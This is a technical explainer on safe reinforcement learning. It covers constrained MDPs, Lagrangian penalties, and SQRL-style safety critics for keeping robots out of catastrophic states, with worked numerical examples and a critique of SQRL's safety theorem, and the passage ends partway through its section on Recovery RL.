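# Safety critics and constrained model-based policy optimisation for avoiding catastrophic states

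## What it takes to keep a learning agent out of catastrophic states

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep out of unsafe states, which are states the designers never want it to enter, such as a robot's fall or a car's collision. Each entry into an unsafe state is a violation, and an unsafe state is catastrophic if nobody can undo it. Ideally the agent avoids violations during training as well as afterwards, but this is difficult because it normally learns which actions are bad by trying them.

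Researchers have developed two families of methods for keeping a learning agent out of catastrophic states. One trains a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation. The other trains the agent inside a learned simulator, where crashes do no harm. Both take most of their techniques from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Rewards, Q-functions and the Bellman equation

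At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (a robot's joint angles and speeds, say) and picks an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$, which is usually partly random, so $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets. This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

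The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count now. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. We can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process ends at the next step. On that interpretation, an agent that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ looks about two seconds ahead, which is ample for a robot arm but short for a lorry.

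The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')$$

Under this equation, an action's value is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of whatever the agent does next. For the best possible policy, the average over next actions $a'$ becomes a maximum. The equation is useful because it lets the agent learn about the whole future one step at a time. After each step, the agent can move its estimate on the left slightly towards the value on the right.

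Murphy gives an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three squares and earns a reward of 1 for leaving by the far end. All Q-values start at zero and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the first episode the agent reaches the exit by chance, and the value of its last move becomes 1. In the second episode the value of the move before that becomes 0.9, and in the third the value of the one before that becomes 0.81. In this example, reward information spreads back one square per episode, starting only once the agent has reached the exit. If the exit were a cliff, the agent would have to go over it before any Q-value changed.

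Real tasks have too many states to list in a table, so neural networks replace the table. An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the values that determine which actions the actor learns to favour. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) points out that the actor also affects the critic, because it determines what data the critic learns from. Many such methods store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. Each transition can then be used many times, and the buffer can also hold experience from older policies or data recorded before training began.

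Soft actor-critic and trust-region methods come up repeatedly in this literature. Soft actor-critic learns from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for randomness, which keeps it trying different actions. Trust-region methods limit how much each update can change the policy, usually by capping the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

### Learning about danger by meeting it

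To learn anything new, an agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed safe exploration among the field's practical problems, observed that common exploration rules have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Under the simplest rule, the agent occasionally takes a random action. This is harmless in a video game, but it can make a physical robot fall, and a fall during training does as much damage as one after deployment.

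The standard theory is not much help either. Liaw and Plaut (2025) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all of the theory assumes every error is recoverable, for instance because rewards have a lower bound or the environment resets after each episode. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. They illustrate the obstacle with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two available actions has unboundedly good results and the other has unboundedly bad ones. Nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, so the agent can only guess.

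Their own model gives the agent slightly more information. In each round it sees an input and either follows an existing policy, which works well on familiar inputs, or abstains and scores zero. They still prove two negative results. If inputs can be extreme enough, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss relative to the best choices. And if every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero, because the agent cannot experiment safely. In this second case, abstaining averts disaster, but the agent never learns whether acting would have scored better.

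An agent needs some prior knowledge to avoid catastrophic states entirely, as *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes. This knowledge can come from a full description of the constraint, a fallback action that is always safe, or a human mentor whom the agent can ask. Without any of these, the realistic aim is fewer violations. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set this aim for their own method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their agent receives only a yes-or-no signal of failure from the environment, so when it learns purely from its own experience it must fail a few times, and they try to keep the failure rate low.

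In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) consider it wasteful for an agent to learn what to avoid by committing violations, because engineers can often say in advance what counts as one, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. A model-free algorithm, which learns values or policies without learning to predict the next state, typically cannot use that knowledge and has to commit some violations first.

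### Constrained problems and Lagrange multipliers

The obvious way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent accepts crashes in exchange for more reward, and if it is too large, the agent may do best by standing still. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem when they trained a humanoid robot to squat. A standard algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well as their own constrained method, provided they picked the right penalty weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. When they trained a drone to avoid obstacles, raising the penalties made the standard algorithm unstable.

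A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two goals apart. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost $c$, which in the simplest case is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. The agent must solve

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward over an episode, $J_c$ is the expected total cost (with or without discounting) and $d$ is a limit that the designers set. The usual reference for this formulation is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, and Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, still describe it as the common one.

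Many algorithms solve a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ that folds the constraint back into a single objective:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy while holding $\lambda$ fixed. The second measures the cost $\hat{J}_c$ of recent episodes and adjusts the penalty weight, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{J}_c - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. If the limit $d$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.5, a measured cost of 0.3 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, and a measured cost of 0.06 lowers it by 0.02.

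This removes the guesswork about the penalty, but the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. The penalty therefore reaches the right size only after violations have occurred, which is a serious weakness when a violation could be catastrophic. Mestres and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally don't guarantee that the policy meets the constraint throughout learning. Hao and colleagues add that the updates can be unstable because the multiplier is sensitive to the shifting balance between reward and safety.

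### Expected cost is not the probability of a violation

The constraint in a CMDP applies to an average, so policies with very different probabilities of a violation can satisfy the same limit. Suppose one robot brushes a wall exactly once in every episode, while another has no violations in 99 episodes out of 100 and 100 violations in the remaining one. Both average one violation per episode, so both satisfy a limit of $d = 1$, even though the probability of at least one violation in an episode is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second.

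Which robot is worse depends on what a violation does. If the first contact is fatal, the first robot is a hundred times worse. The second is worse if single scrapes do little damage and only a long run of them wrecks the machine. *SteinGate* (2026) addresses the second pattern, in which a policy meets its limit by offsetting rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. The problem remains even with strong guarantees. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its agent executes during learning meets the expected-cost limit, but states that this does not bound the cost of any single run.

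If the first violation ends the episode, as when a walking robot falls, the number of violations is always 0 or 1, so the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a violation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues rely on this. A very tight limit on expected cost also helps in other settings, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the probability at or below 1%. However, a low probability of violation doesn't guarantee a low expected cost. A policy with 100 violations in one episode out of a thousand, and none in the rest, has a violation probability of only 0.1%, but its expected cost is 0.1, ten times the limit.

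Discounting also weakens the link between a cost limit and the probability of catastrophe. Mestres and colleagues derive a bound on that probability under a discounted cost limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit meant to hold the probability to 1% guarantees only that it stays below about 1.7% over episodes of 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, although a stricter limit can restore the guarantee.

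Mestres and colleagues allow for directly constraining the probability of leaving the safe region in their theory, but in their experiments this tended to stall learning, possibly because one yes-or-no result per episode is such a sparse signal. They went back to a cost for every step, smoothed so that it also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. Designers care most about the probability, but it was a poor thing to train on, and this is a large part of why methods in this field rely so heavily on step-by-step information about danger.

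### The car that can no longer stop

Thomas and colleagues use an example of two cars and a pedestrian to illustrate a further difficulty. Neither car has hit anyone yet, but while one can still brake in time, the other is so close and so fast that it will hit the pedestrian whatever the driver does.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the collision is already certain. At half the speed, the car needs just over 6 metres and can easily stop in time.

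The fast car is in an irrecoverable state, meaning one that is not yet unsafe but will lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Thomas and colleagues call both irrecoverable states and failures "unsafe", while Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the word only for failures. The narrower usage is clearer because identifying the two kinds of state requires different knowledge. A designer can define a collision without knowing anything about brakes, but listing the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the car moves, which the agent has yet to learn.

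A safety indicator returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. It returns 0 for the fast car, and by the time it returns 1, the last decision that could have prevented the unsafe state is seconds in the past. Thomas and colleagues assume that any irrecoverable state leads to a violation within at most $H^*$ steps. For the car, $H^*$ is its stopping time, or 25 steps at ten decisions a second. The assumption is reasonable for cars and falling robots, but it excludes cases where the damage is certain and may take arbitrarily long to appear.

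Hao and colleagues make a related distinction that depends on the policy, between the states that satisfy the constraints now and the smaller set from which the current policy will keep satisfying them forever. A bad driver may be bound to crash from 40 metres away, where a good one would stop with room to spare. An agent that learns to estimate danger under a poor early policy can therefore treat states as dangerous even though a better policy would handle them easily. Such boundaries seem to be learnable, at least in simple cases. In an emergency-braking problem, the boundary their method learned followed the true one over most of the state space.

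### Two ways to get an early warning

An agent cannot prevent a violation that has already happened, so it needs a warning beforehand. Safety critics and constrained model-based methods provide this warning in different ways.

Safety critics apply the Bellman equation to violations instead of rewards, so the estimated risk of a crash spreads back to the states and actions that precede it, just as the reward spread along Murphy's corridor. The main examples are SQRL, Recovery RL and conservative safety critics, which differ mostly in what they do once the estimated risk is high. They all share the problem from the cliff example, which is that the critic cannot learn about violations until someone or something supplies examples of them.

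Constrained model-based methods, which include Safe MBPO and Constrained MBPO, train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then train the policy on imagined rollouts generated by this network, so that it can make mistakes there instead of in the real environment. A policy can in principle learn to avoid a crash that has never happened, but only if the predictions are accurate enough, and errors compound as each prediction feeds into the next. Safety critics and constrained model-based methods both require someone to specify which states are unsafe.

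Papers in this area judge a new method against baselines, which are established methods that the authors run on the same tasks. Thomas and colleagues, for example, compared Safe MBPO with Recovery RL, SQRL and two other constrained methods, all in the versions published with Recovery RL's code. They left out conservative safety critics because no code was available. So a method's record as a baseline depends partly on whose implementation people use and how carefully they tune it. Chance plays a part as well. Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning vary so much from run to run that valid conclusions are hard to draw, and Thomas and colleagues, like Mestres and colleagues, averaged over five runs. (Confusingly, "baseline" has another meaning in the same literature: a quantity that some algorithms subtract from the return to make their updates less noisy.)

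A method can remain a baseline for years. In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues still compared their work with constrained policy optimisation (a trust-region method from 2017) and a Lagrangian method from 2019.

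## SQRL: a Q-function that estimates the probability of failure

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which splits training into two phases so that most failures happen where failure does little harm. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier version of its task, in a simulator or under human supervision, and learns a safety critic from its failures. During fine-tuning, it learns the real task and uses the critic to reject actions that look too risky.

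The agent's only information about danger is a yes-or-no safety indicator, $I(s)$. Entering an unsafe state ends the episode, so each episode contains at most one violation, or failure. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the indicator is easy to supply, because it is obvious when a robot has fallen over. Specifying in advance which postures and speeds lead to a fall is much harder, so the critic has to learn this.

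### From a yes-or-no signal to a risk estimate

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. Let $T$ be the number of steps until it first enters an unsafe state, with $T = \infty$ if it never does. The safety Q-function is the expected value of the safety discount $g$ raised to the power $T$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g^{T}\,\big]$$

A failure right now counts as 1, a failure at the next step as $g$, a failure two steps away as $g^2$, and no failure as 0. To learn this one step at a time, the agent needs it in the form of a Bellman equation. If $s$ is already unsafe, then $T = 0$ and the value is 1. If not, one step passes, which costs a factor of $g$, and what remains is the value of the next state and action. Combining the two cases gives

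$$Q^\pi(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\; g\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')$$

With $g = 1$, the quantity inside the expectation is 1 if the agent ever fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the value is the probability of ever failing. With $g < 1$, a future failure counts for less than 1, which makes the value lower than that probability.

Failure ends the episode, and the factor $(1 - I(s))$ encodes this by stopping the count at the first failure. Without it, the equation would define an ordinary Q-function with $I$ as the cost, and at $g = 1$ its value would be the expected number of violations rather than the probability of at least one.

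Geibel and Wysotzki proved the equality under both conditions in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005). They assigned a cost of 1 once, when the process leaves an error state for a final resting state, so the total cost of an episode is always 0 or 1. They preferred this to a large negative reward for errors because the designer cannot tell from such a penalty how likely an error is.

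Setting $g = 1$ gives the true probability, but one reason to use a smaller value is that the Bellman equation at $g = 1$ no longer has a unique solution. For a robot that stands still forever and never falls, the equation becomes $Q = Q$, which any number satisfies, whereas at $g = 0.7$ it becomes $Q = 0.7\,Q$, which only 0 satisfies. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a branch of control theory that tracks the smallest safety margin along a trajectory instead of a probability. Over an unlimited horizon, repeated updates without a discount may not converge, so researchers add one. The safe set that the agent learns is then exact only in the limit as the discount approaches 1.

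To train the critic, a neural network with weights $\psi$, Srinivasan and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\psi(s,a) - \big[I(s) + (1-I(s))\,g\,\bar{Q}(s',a')\big]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is a copy of the network whose weights lag behind, which keeps the target from shifting with every update.

A classifier that predicts whether the next state is unsafe would be simpler, but it could get every label right for the car that can no longer stop and still give no warning while there was time to brake. The safety critic learns from the same one-step labels, and it can predict later failures only because the Bellman equation passes the estimated probability of failure back from later states to earlier ones.

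### What the safety discount hides

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A has a 10% chance of failure at the next step and is safe otherwise, while action B leads to certain failure in five steps. At $g = 1$, their values are 0.1 and 1, the true probabilities of failure. At $g = 0.6$, their values are $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$. B is ten times as likely to end in failure, but the critic gives it only a slightly higher value, and a threshold of 0.1 allows both actions.

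A failure that is certain to happen $n$ steps ahead has the value $g^n$, so the agent rejects an action that leads to it only if $g^n$ exceeds the risk threshold $\varepsilon$. We can therefore calculate how many steps of warning published settings give. Thomas and colleagues list theirs in an appendix to the comparison described in the previous section. They tried discounts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, picked the pair that worked best for Recovery RL on each task, and used the same pair for SQRL.

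| Settings | Safety discount $g$ | Risk threshold $\varepsilon$ | Earliest rejection of a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps ahead |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, navigation | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps ahead |
| Thomas and colleagues, ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps ahead |
| Thomas and colleagues, hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps ahead |
| Thomas and colleagues, cheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps ahead |
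| Thomas and colleagues, humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step ahead |

A short warning is enough only if the agent can still recover when it comes. The fast car, 20 metres from the pedestrian, hits them after about 1.4 seconds even under full braking, or 14 steps at ten decisions a second. With $g = 0.7$, the value of braking in that state is $0.7^{14}$, or about 0.007, although the collision is certain. Lowering the threshold below this value would catch the case, but it would also reject every action with a 1% chance of failure at the next step, because that chance also gives a value of 0.007. The critic combines the probability of a failure and the number of steps until it happens into one number, so no threshold can treat them separately.

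There are still good reasons to choose a small discount. Srinivasan and colleagues use one to limit how far back a failure signal travels. *Bresa* (2025), which uses a similar critic on robots that make contact with objects, justifies a separate safety discount by arguing that risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does. A small discount also helps early in training, when the policy fails often. Suppose an early policy has a 1% chance of falling at every step of a 500-step episode. It falls in 99% of episodes, so with $g = 1$ almost every action at the start of an episode would score close to 1, and the scores would hardly separate good actions from bad. With $g = 0.7$ a typical action scores about 0.02, so an action that is about to cause a fall stands out.

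We can also read the discount as a random time limit. A discount of $g$ corresponds to a limit that averages $1/(1-g)$ steps, which is 3.3 steps for $g = 0.7$ and 2 steps for $g = 0.5$. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses this reading to set the horizon of its safety filter. On this reading, SQRL's critic estimates the probability that the agent fails within a rather short random time limit.

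### A fixed window instead of a discount

A critic can avoid this fading by predicting whether the agent will fail within a fixed number of steps. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained an early version in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). After each catastrophe, they put the preceding $k$ states into a "danger buffer", and trained a classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. They then penalised the agent for entering states that the classifier rated as dangerous.

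*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) developed the idea for a simulated four-legged robot. It labels each step of recorded runs by whether the robot fails within the next $H$ steps, and trains the critic to predict that label. With a window of 25 steps, an ideal critic of this kind would give action A a risk of 0.1 and action B a risk of 1, so the five-step delay before B's failure no longer lowers B's estimated risk.

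The actual training is more complicated than this ideal. The loss gives distant failures less weight, by a factor of 0.95 per step, because a fall that comes much later may have had other causes. An inevitable failure still shows up in the estimate, since there are no safe examples from the same situation to pull it down. Unsafe examples make up 80% of each training batch so that the critic doesn't forget rare failures, and the estimate relies on the more pessimistic members of a group of five critics. The output is therefore better understood as a cautious score than as a true probability.

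Ju and colleagues compared windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps while disturbing the robot with pushes and noisy actions. The 1-step window missed failures that developed slowly. The 50-step window was harder to train and could make the robot so cautious that it earned less reward and sometimes failed more often. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second, although the hyperparameter table in their appendix lists a window of 5.

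In tests with pushes, the critic flagged failures about 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 for SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. Some of this extra warning may come more from flagging failure readily than from predicting it better, because 30 steps is longer than the window and the two predictors had about the same overall accuracy on flat ground, 62%.

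This is much more warning than the one to three steps in Thomas and colleagues' settings, though steps on different robots differ in length. The labels don't include failures just beyond the window, so the designers still need some idea of how long a robot takes to fall once it can no longer recover. Each label also describes what happened under the policy that made the recording, whereas SQRL's critic can reuse an old transition by evaluating what the current policy would do next.

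### Pre-training with a masked policy

SQRL turns the critic's estimates into behaviour by masking. The masked policy $\bar{\pi}$ keeps the original policy's preferences among acceptable actions and gives every other action a probability of zero:

$$\bar{\pi}(a|s) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi(a|s) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot's actions are continuous, so it cannot check them all. It samples a handful from its policy, discards those whose estimated probability of failure is above the threshold, and picks one of the rest, favouring actions that are more likely under the policy.

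Pre-training has to include failures for the critic to learn from, so Srinivasan and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness. When they collect data for the critic, they also seek out actions scoring just under the threshold, because these best reveal the boundary between safe and unsafe. The quadruped is pre-trained for 500,000 steps, as many as it later trains for on the real task, and the robot hand is pre-trained for a million.

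The critic estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes an action and then follows some policy, so the estimate depends on that policy. Training on a replay buffer full of early, random behaviour would make the critic overestimate the risk. If a robot takes one careful step and then flails and falls, a critic trained on this data will rate the careful step as dangerous, although a competent robot would have kept walking. Srinivasan and colleagues want the critic to estimate risk under the masked policy, which is closer to how the agent will behave later, so they train it on a small, separate buffer of that policy's recent runs. On the quadruped, this kind of online training led to fewer falls during pre-training and higher reward during fine-tuning.

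The arrangement is circular, since the critic determines the mask and the mask determines the policy whose risk the critic estimates. At the start, the critic gives most actions a high probability of failure, so the mask excludes many safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a workaround in an appendix. They collect runs with the masked policy, but when they compute the target for the loss, they sample the next action $a'$ from the unmasked policy. The critic therefore estimates the risk of taking an action and then behaving without the mask. This will usually overestimate the masked policy's risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately aim for an overestimate in their own method.

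The discount and the threshold depend on the task. Srinivasan and colleagues tune them during pre-training, because trying bad values on the real task would cause failures.

### Fine-tuning on the real task

The agent begins the real task with its pre-trained policy and applies the mask to every action. If masking were the only safeguard, the policy underneath could keep proposing dangerous actions and leave the mask to reject them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore add a Lagrangian term to the policy's objective, which (leaving out soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness) becomes

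$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \nu\,(\varepsilon - Q(s,a)) \,\big]$$

The multiplier $\nu$ rises while the proposed actions have an average risk above $\varepsilon$, which pushes the policy towards safer ones.

In the Lagrangian methods of the previous section, the penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit. SQRL's penalty depends on predicted failures, so it can rise before the agent has ever failed on the real task. This helps only if the predictions are still accurate on that task.

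When every sampled action exceeds the threshold, SQRL takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot, which then earned little reward for the rest of the episode. In an irrecoverable state, however, every action leads to failure and has a value of the form $g^n$, so SQRL picks the action that delays failure longest. The failure indicator is binary, so the critic cannot distinguish a gentle collision from a violent one.

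*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded measure of harm. Its critic estimates the worst harm over the rest of the trajectory. A filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm within the limit, and if no action can do that, it moves towards the least harmful one. When pushed hard, the paper's humanoid robot gives up its balance and falls away from a nearby person. SQRL could not be designed to do this, because its indicator marks states only as safe or unsafe, and this behaviour requires designers to specify how bad each unsafe state is.

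### The safety theorem and its four assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\varepsilon$. They make four assumptions, which they adopt for the analysis but not for the experiments:

- **An exact critic.** After pre-training, the critic gives the true discounted probability of failure for every state and action the agent has experienced.
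- **No small risks.** If an action can lead to an unsafe state at all, it does so with a probability greater than $\varepsilon$.
- **Full coverage.** The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
- **A way out.** In every state that is not unsafe, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another state that is not unsafe.

The proof is by contradiction. To exceed the limit, the masked policy must at some point take an action that can lead directly to an unsafe state. By assumption, any such action does so with probability above $\varepsilon$. An exact critic would therefore have given the action a value above $\varepsilon$, and the mask would have removed it. The agent can still act, because a safe action is always available.

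This argument proves more than the theorem states. If the mask removes every action that can lead directly to failure, the agent never fails. We should examine the assumptions closely because this result is so strong.

The proof also doesn't account for the discount. An action that fails at the next step with probability $P$ contributes only $g \times P$ to the critic's value, so the mask is sure to remove it only if $g \times P$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, but the assumption guarantees only that $P$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. For example, with the default settings of $g = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a robot might be able to either stand still safely or lunge forward for more reward with a 12% chance of falling. The risk is above 10%, so the assumption holds. If the pre-trained policy almost always stands still, an exact critic's value for a lunge is about $0.7 \times 0.12 = 0.084$, which is below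 $\varepsilon$, so the mask allows it. A new policy can then lunge at every step. Its discounted probability of failure is 0.22, more than twice the limit, and it has a 72% chance of falling within ten steps.

The critic underestimates the risk here because it still estimates the probability of failure for one lunge followed by the old, cautious behaviour. A critic that was exact for the new policy would give repeated lunging a failure probability of 0.22 and reject it. One of the paper's corollaries assumes that the critic is updated for each new policy, but the published fine-tuning algorithm updates only the policy and the multipliers.

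If the critic stays accurate as the policy changes, it follows almost immediately that the policy meets the limit, because every action the mask allows has a discounted risk below $\varepsilon$. We can then drop the assumption about small risks, but the guarantee is weak. At the default settings, a robot that falls with probability 4.7% at every step has a discounted risk just under 0.1, so it meets the limit even though it has a 99% chance of falling within 100 steps.

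Of the four assumptions, the one about small risks is doubtful wherever a robot's movements are noisy, because the chance of slipping off an edge then shrinks gradually with distance from it. There will usually be places where the chance is 5% or 1%.

An SQRL-style critic can be far from exact even in conditions like those it trained on. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained one, with the same Bellman equation, to predict failures in three robot manipulation tasks. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic catches and the share of safe runs that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The critic scored 0.85 when the robot had to pull a block from the middle of a stack and 0.70 when a real arm had to plug in a USB connector. When the robot had to carry a nut to a peg, the critic scored 0.52 and caught only 23% of the unsafe runs.

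They also tested what happens without full coverage, by changing the appearance and layout of the simulated scenes and by adding distracting objects and moving cables around the USB slot. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.66 on the blocks and from 0.70 to 0.58 on the USB task. Shithil and Liu respond with a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports each prediction, so the robot can treat an unfamiliar action as risky. Under the same changes, their critic scored 0.80 on the blocks and 0.74 on the USB task. On the USB task, acting on uncertainty as well as predicted risk roughly halved unsafe events compared with acting on predicted risk alone.

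The coverage assumption is particularly odd for SQRL, because the method is meant to carry safety knowledge over to a new task. A robot that has only practised walking slowly will meet new states when it speeds up. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as future work.

The assumption that every safe state offers some chance of reaching another safe state is too strong without randomness and too weak with it. Without randomness, the agent could always step from one safe state to another, which rules out irrecoverable states such as that of the fast car just before its collision. With randomness, a "non-zero chance" could be one in a thousand, and an action like that would never pass the mask. Eisele and colleagues use a more demanding condition, under which a state is viable only if some policy can keep the agent safe from there with high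 probability for a set number of steps. SQRL's proof similarly needs an action with risk below the threshold in every state the agent reaches. When there isn't one, the agent falls back on its least risky action, and the limit no longer applies.

The critic may still be useful despite these limitations. Zhang and colleagues describe their own learned, discounted critic as a practical estimate of safety rather than a formal certificate, and that description fits SQRL's critic equally well. Whether the estimate is good enough has to be tested in experiments.

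### Three simulated tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with plain soft actor-critic and several earlier safe methods on three simulated tasks. They pre-trained every method in the same way, so extra pre-training alone cannot explain SQRL's advantage.

In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal while random noise disturbs its movements. The direct route crosses a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and a longer route goes safely around them. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%.

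In the locomotion task, a quadruped that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to move at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning with SQRL, and about three times as often with plain soft actor-critic. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, avoiding many of the sharp drops in performance that plain soft actor-critic had when it tried new behaviour that ended in falls. Another version of the task increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25% to test the critic under changed physics.

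In the manipulation task, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it, and further than it had during pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but plain soft actor-critic turned it better. The safety critic seems to have been too cautious, rejecting movements that the harder task required.

In the quadruped experiment, the most informative of the three, SQRL cut falls by two thirds without any loss of performance. But the robot would not have fallen at all if the theorem's assumptions had held and its proof had allowed for the discount. A 5% fall rate is tolerable for a sturdy robot on a soft floor, but far too high where a single failure is catastrophic.

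A last experiment tested whether changing the risk threshold changes how cautious the agent is. In the navigation task, with stronger noise than before, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 took the long way around the lava, and an agent with a threshold of 0.2 crossed the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues saw the same pattern over several trials. The threshold clearly affects the agent's caution, but its value is hard to interpret. A threshold of 0.2 does not mean that the agent accepts a 20% chance of falling into the lava, because the critic discounts later failures. At the navigation task's discount of 0.65, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 also makes the agent reject actions that lead to certain failure within six steps, rather than three. The cautious agent may have avoided the bridge because it accepted less risk, because it reacted to danger earlier, or both.

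## Recovery RL: handing over to a second policy when risk is high

When SQRL's critic rejects an action, the agent picks another from the same policy. This works badly when risk is high, because that policy has mainly learned to earn reward and may not propose any safe action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second policy to bring the agent back to safety.

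### Two policies and one critic

The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's estimate of risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent compares that action's estimated risk with the threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

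The critic $Q$ uses the same Bellman equation as SQRL's critic. It rates actions as well as states, so the agent can hand over to the recovery policy before taking a dangerous action. With a critic that rated only states, the agent would hand over after it had already reached a dangerous state. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action.

The critic learns from what the agent does, so it estimates the risk of taking an action and then continuing to switch between the two policies. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, argue that this can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a robot is about to move its gripper near a vase. The recovery policy alone could always retreat safely from there, but the two policies together have a 30% chance of knocking the vase over, because the critic sometimes allows an unsafe action. With a risk threshold of 0.2, the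 agent will not go near the vase.

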